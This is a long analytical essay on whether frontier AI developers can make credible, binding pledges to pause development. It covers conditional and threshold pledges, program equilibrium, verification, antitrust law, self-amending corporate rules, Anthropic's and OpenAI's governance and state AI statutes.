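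In the quarterly race, no possible punishment outweighs a permanent lead worth 5 a quarter, because Arden is sure to enjoy it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the companies share a danger. A company that pulls ahead of safety research may lose everything, so it can have good reason to hold back even when its lead would last. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Any concern for the wider harm would make restraint easier to sustain.

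This reply works only if the developers believe in the danger. The prospect of disaster won't deter a company from pursuing the prize if it thinks the risk is small, or trusts itself to handle it better than its rivals would. State penalties could still deter such a company, unless winning the race put it beyond the state's reach.

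## Whether pledges that depend on other developers' pledges can take effect

A developer that won't pause alone can still offer to pause if its rivals do. The offer seems safe, because the developer need not fall behind. Developers can all sincerely make this offer and still keep racing, even though none of them then seems to have any reason left to delay pausing.

Suppose Arden pledges to pause if Brock pauses, and Brock pledges to pause if Arden pauses. Each breaks its pledge only if it races while the other pauses.

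| Arden | Brock | Arden's pledge | Brock's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | kept | kept |
| pauses | races | kept | broken |
| races | pauses | broken | kept |
| races | races | kept | kept |

The problem is in the last row. Oliver Black, a philosopher who has written a book on agreements, points out that two conditional promises of this form are both satisfied when neither party does what it promised. Arden and Brock could therefore race for ten years without either one breaking its promise.

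The pledges are still useful because they rule out the two middle rows. If Arden trusts Brock to keep its pledge, Arden can start the pause itself without fearing that it will be alone for long. In the quarterly race described earlier, each developer gets 3 a quarter if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. Suppose Brock needs one quarter to confirm that Arden has paused. By going first, Arden loses 1 in that quarter and gains 2 in every later one, which is worth doing if its discount factor is at least 1/3. If Brock needs a year, the minimum rises to about 0.76. This calculation depends on Brock's pledge but not on Arden's. A conditional pledge gives another developer a reason to go first, so it achieves nothing if every developer makes one and then waits.

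Replacing "if" with "if and only if" does not change the last row. Having each developer pledge to pause once the other is *bound* to pause does not help either, because each would again be waiting for the other. Better wording would have to exclude the last row without requiring any developer to pause alone.

### Threshold contracts

One solution is to make the pledge depend on signatures instead of conduct. In a threshold contract, each developer signs a promise to pause that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Brock can sign even if nobody has paused or is bound to pause, which avoids the circularity. Once Arden and Brock have both signed "I will pause when two developers have signed this", the condition is met and both must pause. Many treaties take effect this way. The Paris Agreement on climate change came into force only after at least 55 countries, producing at least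 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined.

Developers may differ in how many others must pause before they will. For example, five developers might require 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others respectively. If they decide in public, one after another, the developer that requires no others pauses first. The developer that requires one other then pauses, followed by the one that requires two, and so on until all five have paused.

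If the first developer needed 1 other to pause first instead of 0, none of the five would start, even though all would still be content to pause together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same effect in crowds in 1978. He imagined a hundred people who would join a riot after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 others had joined. All of them riot, but if the person who needs 1 other needs 2 instead, only one person does. Two industries with almost identical attitudes to a pause could therefore behave in opposite ways, so the absence of a pause is poor evidence that developers don't want one.

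A third party can help the second group of five put their pledges into effect. Each developer sends the third party a sealed signature stating how many others it needs, and the third party looks for the largest group that meets every member's requirement. A group of *k* is possible if at least *k* developers need no more than *k* − 1 others. With needs of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a group of five is possible, so the third party announces all five signatures at once.

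But the holder can't make developers willing to pause, and whether the others still pause can depend on which developer refuses. Suppose the developer that needed 0 others refuses to sign, which leaves four developers that need 1, 2, 3 and 4. The most demanding one can have only three others, so it drops out. The next can then have only two, so it drops out too, and the last two follow for the same reason. If the developer that needed 4 had refused instead, the remaining four would still have paused.

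Developers may also withhold their signatures to gain an advantage. If four signatures out of five are enough for the pledge to take effect, each developer would like to be the one that doesn't sign, so that it can race while the others pause. Requiring all five removes this temptation, because the others won't be bound to pause unless it signs too. But it also lets any developer that would rather race block the pledge.

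The holder only has to keep the signatures sealed and count them correctly, so it needs much less trust than it would if it decided when a company must halt its training. But the contract only determines when the duty to pause begins. After that, each developer is bound by an ordinary promise to the other signatories, which it can't cancel by editing a document but can still break.

### Policies that read each other

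A different solution lets each developer's rule depend on the content of the other's rule. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Arden might submit a program that pauses if Brock's program is identical to it and races otherwise. If Brock submits the same program, both pause. Brock can't gain by submitting a different one, because Arden would then race.

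This program needs an exact match, so if Brock writes a rule with the same effect but puts a comma in a different place, both developers race. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

Two such programs would cooperate, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. The proof uses the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem about formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", then it can prove *P*.

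Let *A* mean that Arden pauses, *B* that Brock pauses, and □*P* that there is a proof of *P*. The two rules are *A* ↔ □*B* and *B* ↔ □*A*.

1. Suppose there is a proof of "*A* and *B*".
2. Then there is a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
3. Because there is a proof of *B*, Arden pauses. Because there is a proof of *A*, Brock pauses. So *A* and *B* are both true.
4. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
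5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both developers pause.

If two developers each pledge to pause if and only if the other pauses, they can keep their pledges by both pausing or by both racing. They can rule out both racing if each instead pledges to pause if and only if it can prove that the other will pause. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, this pledge also keeps a developer from pausing when its rival intends to race, because there will be no proof that the rival will pause.

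Small changes in the rule can reverse the result. If each developer adopts the seemingly more generous policy of pausing *unless* it can prove that the other will race, both will race. The proof is the same five steps with "races" in place of "pauses".

The argument assumes that each side can see the other's whole decision procedure, knows that this procedure is the one that will run, and has enough time to find the proof. It also assumes that both sides reason in compatible systems. A company's policy meets none of these conditions well. A phrase like "strong evidence" doesn't determine an answer the way a line of code does, and the company can amend the policy after its rival has read it. To prove that Arden will pause, Brock would have to know how Arden's directors think as well as what C0 says.

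Companies could imitate part of the idea. Arden could pledge to pause at X once Brock adopts the same clause and a rule against repealing it at short notice. Arden's pledge would then depend on a published text that Brock can adopt today. In practice, this is a threshold contract with two signatories.

### What developers have written

Developers' actual texts are less exact. Anthropic lists three scenarios in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its policy. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. OpenAI has two clauses about rivals. One is the escape clause in its Preparedness Framework. The other is in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, which committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines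 AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

| Clause | Trigger | Judge | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Anthropic | "Clear evidence" about competitors | It delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
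| Anthropic's competitors are safe | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Anthropic | "Strong evidence" | It delays as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could match a significant improvement at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | "Strong evidence" | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
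| OpenAI's Charter | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" nears AGI first | OpenAI, with details left to case-by-case agreements | No fixed standard, but typically a better-than-even chance of success within two years | It stops competing and assists |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation | It may lower its own safeguards, within limits |
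| Google DeepMind's framework | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Not stated, so presumably Google DeepMind | Not stated | It may not adopt some measures itself |

The second Anthropic scenario comes closest to "I pause if you pause", and it has the same flaw. Suppose Arden and Brock both adopt it, both have highly capable models, and neither can make a strong argument for safety. Then neither company's clause applies, so both may carry on. The word "all" makes this worse in a larger industry, because one careless competitor is enough to stop the clause from applying to anyone.

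The scenario in which Anthropic is ahead requires no restraint from other developers. Anthropic is then like the developer that needs 0 others, but only while its lead lasts. Delaying uses up the lead, which tends to make the clause lapse, so the clause can delay development only by the length of the lead. This may be deliberate, since Anthropic wrote the new policy to avoid falling behind less careful rivals. When Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research in July, it also limited the circumstances in which these two scenarios could require a delay.

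Doubt about rivals has opposite effects under Anthropic's clauses and OpenAI's escape clause. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. It must delay only on clear or strong evidence, so it is usually free to continue when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is being reckless before it relaxes anything, so its safeguards stay in place when it doesn't know. This counts in favour of OpenAI's clause, even for someone who objects to having an escape clause at all. Google DeepMind's framework sets no standard of evidence, so it is hard for a rival to know what would satisfy the company.

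The Charter's clause has a better structure than a mutual promise to pause. Its trigger depends on who is ahead, so if two companies adopted it and agreed about their positions, only the one behind would have to give way. However, the company behind decides whether the leader is safety-conscious, and companies rarely think well of a rival that is ahead of them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) described Anthropic as currently winning the race and beating OpenAI. Someone could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's promise then applied, but OpenAI could deny that AGI was near enough or that Anthropic qualified, and the Charter names nobody who could overrule it.

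An industry-wide agreement might also make precautions easier. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect them against the strongest plausible attackers *outside* a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard their model weights against one another. Each new member would reduce the threats that existing members had to defend against, which gives even a reluctant developer some reason to join once others have. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their safety and whether the arguments are good enough.

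### Promises and appeals in 2026

Several prominent people called for a slower pace of AI development during 2026, but they committed to less than their words might suggest. In June, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that could design and develop their own successors without human help. In it, the company says that this "recursive self-improvement" has not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

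*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the passage that attracted the most attention. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed for checking on other developers, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a forecast rather than a promise. It belongs in the last row of the table of pledges, along with Hassabis's answer in January about a pause that every competitor joined. Both Anthropic and Hassabis could have been sincere without having to do anything.

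Anthropic made a more modest commitment in June. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the company as saying that the institute would conduct research with others and help build the systems that a credible pause would need.

The petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies followed on 28 July. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories, and called the request narrow. The petition is a request for government action and doesn't commit any signatory to slowing down. Still, it may have been useful preparation. Senior people at rival companies signed the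 same text, so each now knows that the others see the problem, and that the others know this too.

Researchers could make a pledge themselves instead of petitioning a government. Suppose staff at Arden and Brock each signed a promise to stop working on automated AI research once 500 colleagues across the two companies had signed. Nobody would have to resign alone, and a trusted holder could keep the names secret until the number was reached, to protect early signatories from their employers. Arden's board could not repeal the promise, because the staff would owe it to one another. They would still need to agree on what counted as automated AI research. And 500 replaceable engineers might matter less than the 20 people who run the largest training runs, so the number of signatures could be a poor measure of how much the companies would have to slow down.

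*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately and unilaterally. He urged the other two, which need partners, but did not promise them. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so even if all three steps succeeded, they would fall short of the 2023 pledge to pause.

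Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, but it did not yet contain any terms for a joint slowdown that they could have accepted. Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, and notes that the author's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might well like an agreement under which everybody slows down and keeps their place. This is a reason to let somebody else write the terms, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

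Anthropic next promised to write a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap set that date for the framework.

By the end of November, the company had also taken steps that did not depend on other developers' conduct. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a release delay that Amodei said he might extend in January, limits on employees' use of a new model, and evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company. Anthropic would also try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. Amodei again urged others to act when he proposed legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in the same essay.

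The November essay fits awkwardly with the June forecast. There, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. The two statements are compatible if he does not expect anyone to meet the June condition that others verifiably stop as well, but then the forecast means little in practice. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That pledge depends on the company's own beliefs rather than on what its rivals do, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the condition had been met.

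Instead of a mutual promise, he proposes what he calls a race to the top, in which a company adopts a good practice and market forces push others to copy it. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Among the five developers, Anthropic volunteers to be the one that would act without a pledge from any of the others. This seems to have had some effect with evaluators, since the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated similar steps across the industry.

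Starting a pause like this is harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks the safety standard at the "top" is still woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. A company that must stay near the front to have influence can lead by example only in practices that let it stay there.

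A developer may be able to delay a release by six weeks without waiting for others to pledge the same. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. Still, the jump suggests that developers should check how much a short pause would hurt them before making it conditional on everyone else pausing.

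### Verification

A conditional pledge is only as useful as the evidence that its condition has been met. Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and each be able to check that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. According to the passage Constellation Research quotes, the checks must also prevent a bad actor from using a coordinated slowdown to jump ahead in secret.

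So a pause depends on further agreements, and each of these could stall in the same way. Arden may refuse to admit inspectors until Brock does. This could start another regress, in which an agreement to pause rests on an agreement to inspect, which rests on an agreement about who inspects. The chain can end if its last agreement is easy enough for one developer to carry out alone. Admitting a few evaluators is a far smaller burden for a developer than halting its largest training run, so it is much more likely that one will do it without waiting for the others, as Anthropic did.

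Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for making commitments verifiable and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators could supply much of the evidence that Appendix A calls for, if the companies let them share it. An evaluator who has seen that Brock's training has stopped can't help Arden after promising Brock to tell nobody. Developers would have to agree in advance on a short report that evaluators could send to rivals, perhaps only "stopped" or "not stopped", without trade secrets. Evaluators also can't inspect a company that won't admit them or a secret project they don't know about.

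Some kinds of restraint are easier to verify than others. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, and to blocking the training or deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. The first seems easier to check, since an inspector can measure computing power but has to argue about whether a safeguard is good enough. A developer that wants to know whether its rival has kept a bargain may therefore reasonably prefer the first, even though it is cruder.

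### Antitrust law

Even if developers solved these problems, their lawyers might tell them not to sign because of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing any justification, and these ordinarily include agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause would look much like an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would be agreeing not to build or sell new models for a time.

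He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety standards. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a formal contract with one another, the risk is high. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

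A third party that holds signatures to a threshold contract would probably not remove the legal problem either, because it resembles the auditor in this version. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as commitment, notification, verification and consequences for leaving, would also prove that an agreement exists. Separate policies like Appendix A are much safer legally, but they can leave everybody in the last row. If a developer tried to avoid this trade-off by publishing a conditional policy and waiting for its rival to publish a matching one, a court might well treat the two as offer and acceptance if they fitted together as closely as a threshold contract requires.

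Safety may not be a defence under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and called it "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy. Felstead allows that a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by tests more leniently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and could owe triple damages if it lost. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

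US agencies could reduce the uncertainty by announcing that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an earlier article in Lawfare proposed. On 23 February, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into possible new guidance on collaborations between competitors (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). Felstead notes that several submissions raised AI safety. An exemption for the industry would go further. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He thinks agreements between competitors deserve suspicion under antitrust law, and that regulators have good reason to watch an industry in which a few companies hold so much power. He favours a narrow mechanism, with conditions that keep companies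 from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

The legal difficulty largely disappears if the companies don't have to agree. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A government can also restrain two rivals at once, so neither has to go first. The Trump administration did something like this in the summer of 2026, though for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Fortune also says the government acted with few rules and little transparency, so the companies could not have known in advance what would trigger or lift a restriction.

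## Whether amendment rules and outside law end the regress

Arden can repeal C0 on Monday because nothing in its framework slows a repeal. It could add an amendment clause, K, under which its board may change the framework only by a two-thirds vote and after ninety days' public notice. But K is part of the framework too. If the board can use K to replace K with a clause that requires only a simple majority and no notice, K delays the board by only ninety days. If the board can't, some other rule must govern changes to K, and the same question arises about whether anyone can change that rule.

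### A rule that governs its own change

Alf Ross, a Danish jurist and logician, raised this puzzle about constitutions in an article in *Mind* in 1969. Section 88 of the Danish constitution lets parliament change the constitution only by passing a proposal twice, with an election in between, and then winning a referendum. Ross asked whether Denmark could use section 88 to replace section 88. Suber, in *Self-Application*, restates his argument as a deduction, which for Denmark runs roughly as follows:

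1. A change to the constitution is valid if and only if it has gone through the procedure in section 88.
2. A new version, section 88′, has gone through that procedure.
3. So section 88′ is valid.

Suppose section 88′ drops the referendum. It then allows changes that section 88 forbids, and under each version, its own procedure is the only way to change the constitution. The conclusion therefore contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid argument from consistent premises.

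Most people object that the two versions are never in force at the same time. Ross answers that section 88′ has to get its authority from section 88, and the deduction is supposed to show how. The deduction fails whatever dates we attach to the two rules.

Ross thought Denmark could replace section 88 of its constitution. He proposed an unwritten rule above the constitution, under which people must obey the authority that section 88 sets up "until this authority itself points out a successor", then obey the successor, and so on. The new section gets its force from this rule, not from the old section. Nobody can change the unwritten rule, so the regress stops there.

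Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it makes any difference to the law. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (Suber, 1990) points out that 47 of the 50 American states have amended their own amendment clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes for being contradictory, and opponents who would have welcomed another argument never used this one. Suber also thinks Ross had no evidence for his unwritten rule. *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* argues that wanting to avoid a contradiction may be a good reason to make a law, but it doesn't show that the law already exists. And if every law had to follow from an earlier valid law, no legal system could have started.

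Denmark can lawfully change section 88, and Arden's board can change K, whether or not the logic can be repaired. One possible repair is to read section 88 as if it ended with "until replaced by this procedure", but Suber thinks the obvious repairs fail.

Suber explains why by comparing such rules to contracts. Two parties can agree in a contract never to revoke it and later revoke it together, because the clause had force only through their agreement. K has force only through the decision of Arden's board, so the same board can withdraw it. Adding "this clause may not be changed" would not prevent that. Suber finds that courts typically approve changes even to rules that forbid their own amendment, which suggests that Arden could also change C1\*, its pledge not to weaken C0 or the pledge itself.

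How carefully Arden drafts K still matters. Suber had never seen an amendment clause that stated whether it applied to itself. Unless K states that it does, the directors might argue that they can delete it immediately by an ordinary majority. With that statement included, they would have to wait ninety days, during which staff can resign, journalists can ask questions and a regulator can act. Anthropic's clause provides no such delay, and its board could presumably remove the requirement to consult the company's trust after consulting it once more.

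### Whether a board can bind later boards

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A lawmaker with *continuing* power can make any law at any time, except one that would permanently reduce its own power. A lawmaker with *self-embracing* power can make even that law, but its power is no longer unlimited once it does. Suber compares the two to gods and mortals. Pliny the Elder thought mortals were freer than the gods because mortals could kill themselves.

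Arden's board has continuing power over its policies, meaning that next year's directors have the same authority as this year's. They can therefore repeal even a resolution never to repeal C0, just as Hobbes's sovereign could repeal laws that bound him.

But a board also has some self-embracing power, because it can give rights to other people. It can sign a contract that only the other party can release it from. With the stockholders' approval, it can amend the company's charter so that later changes need the consent of a particular class of stock. The next board can't reverse these acts alone. Hart noticed that a parliament might similarly redefine who has to take part in making a certain kind of law, instead of forbidding the law altogether. If Arden's charter required a trust's consent to any weakening of C0, "Arden" would then mean the board and the trust together whenever C0 was at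 issue.

The board and the trust could still repeal C0 together, so this doesn't make it permanent. The question becomes whether they are likely to want to, rather than whether Arden can bind itself.

### Who can undo the restraints at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust come from the company's scaling policy, which the board can rewrite. Under version 3.2, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic's online change log. The trust's main power, to elect and remove a majority of the directors, comes from the charter and is harder to remove. The trust holds this power through a special class of stock, Class T, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The trustees are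 meant to have no financial interest in the company. They choose new trustees, and in 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Trustees who can act only by electing directors would be slow to stop a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. To get a pause, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to instruct the managers.

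The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described the board in early October, when the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had one vacancy. Because the chief executive could break a tie, the trust's three directors would have lost any vote in which the chief executive sided with the other three. The trust could change this by filling the seat, so the weakness lay in its conduct, not its legal powers.

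It is harder to find out who could abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the three ways to amend it in 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, they could instead agree on one with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

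By October 2026 the charter contained no way for stockholders to override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. But the agreement that governs the trust is not public. *loops* presumes that agreement still lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust, which is a reasonable guess given the 2023 arrangement.

Under Anthropic's filing to sell shares, a company owned by its seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and employees get a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) read the whole filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

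If he is right, the restraint forms a circle. The trust chooses most of the directors, the directors supervise the founders who run the company, and the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Hurwicz showed that a circle of guards can work, but only if each guard has its own reason to stay honest. The employees' incentives are mixed, since many joined because of the company's promises about safety, but many would also lose money in a long pause. To force such a pause, the trust would need the support of a good share of the staff. Whether that is a sensible check on the five trustees or a weakness in the arrangement depends on whether one trusts the staff more than the trustees.

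Ordinary investors have little say in this arrangement. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience. The arrangement should also outlast the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most founders have left and their special stock is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody can replace the whole board at once. This makes a hostile takeover harder, whether the board is careful or careless.

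OpenAI relies on a nonprofit instead of a trust. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated terms like these before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. OpenAI has therefore made commitments to outsiders who can sue, which Anthropic's trust does not provide. At first there was little separation inside the company, because nearly the same people sat on both boards.

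Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must therefore balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This means they don't have to maximise profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed factors other than the price.

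The duty to balance does not require a company to pause, though. Experts told ABC News that companies have wide leeway in deciding how to measure their benefit to society, and a board could defend training past X by arguing that the world is better off if a careful developer leads. Directors must consider the people whom a dangerous model might harm, but those people cannot sue over the result. Delaware law allows only stockholders to do so, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Stockholders can also vote with the board to drop the status altogether.

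### What the law requires of a developer's framework

A statute differs from all these devices because the company didn't make it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model passes a threshold. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If Arden keeps C0 in its framework and secretly trains past X, it now violates the law as well as its own commitment.

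But Arden still writes the framework. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework has to cover and leaves the thresholds and precautions to the developer. The developer can also change the framework without anybody's approval, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days of a material change. Arden could therefore repeal C0 on Monday, train past X on Tuesday and publish its reasons three weeks later. A prosecutor might reasonably argue that the old text stays in force until the new one is public, but that would delay Arden only until it published the new text.

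The law thus raises *B*, Arden's loss from breaking the pledge, much more than it raises *A*, its loss from amending the pledge. It still raises *A* somewhat, because a published justification gives critics a text to attack and makes it harder to drop a pledge as quietly as Anthropic did in March 2025.

Even *B* doesn't rise much, because only California's attorney general can sue and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt much more than the fine.

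New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover a breach that the company has hidden or hasn't noticed. But if the audit measures a company against its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by weakening the framework.

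The European Union has addressed this problem more directly through its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the Code agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and record how and why they change it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the framework must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, so signatories can't leave the future levels blank as Anthropic's first policy mostly did. Developers that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU law behind the Code.

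That law obliges the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society, whatever the developers' own frameworks say. If Arden repealed C0, a European regulator could accept that the repeal followed Arden's procedure and still find that Arden was no longer doing enough. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3 percent would be well over $1 billion. Of these laws, this one comes closest to giving C1 some force, but it would protect an adequate level of safety, not C0 in particular. Arden could replace the pause with another precaution if the regulator thought it just as good.

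Developers can also choose which promises to make subject to legal enforcement. OpenAI, for example, keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its more demanding Preparedness Framework. This may be a practical way to serve several regulators at once. But it also means that a strong pledge may be in the document that no regulator enforces, and a developer that fears litigation has a reason to put strong pledges there.

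### Taking a pledge to court

Once a framework has legal force, people start to argue about its wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its High level for cyberattacks, and the group thought the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the model lacked. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A developer can settle such an ambiguity for the future by rewriting the sentence, but under SB 53 somebody else may decide what the old sentence meant.

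The other legal theories predate AI, and each fits only part of the problem. Contract law normally requires an exchange, and most readers of a safety framework have given the developer nothing in return for it. Elon Musk was better placed when he sued OpenAI over what he regarded as its founding promises, because he had given the organisation tens of millions of dollars. A recruit who turned down another job because of C0 might rely on promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a clear promise that somebody reasonably relied on to their detriment. Arden would argue that its amendment clause made it unreasonable to rely on C0 lasting. The recruit would respond by citing whatever Arden's managers said in the interview. If the recruit won, the court would most likely award money and let the training continue.

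US consumer law forbids deceptive business practices. This applies much more readily to a developer that claims to follow its framework while breaking it than to one that openly repeals a pledge it sincerely made. But changing a policy in public is not always a complete defence. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses, for renting out customers' personal details after promising not to. The company had also revised its privacy policy to allow this, and the commission objected to its applying the new policy to details collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

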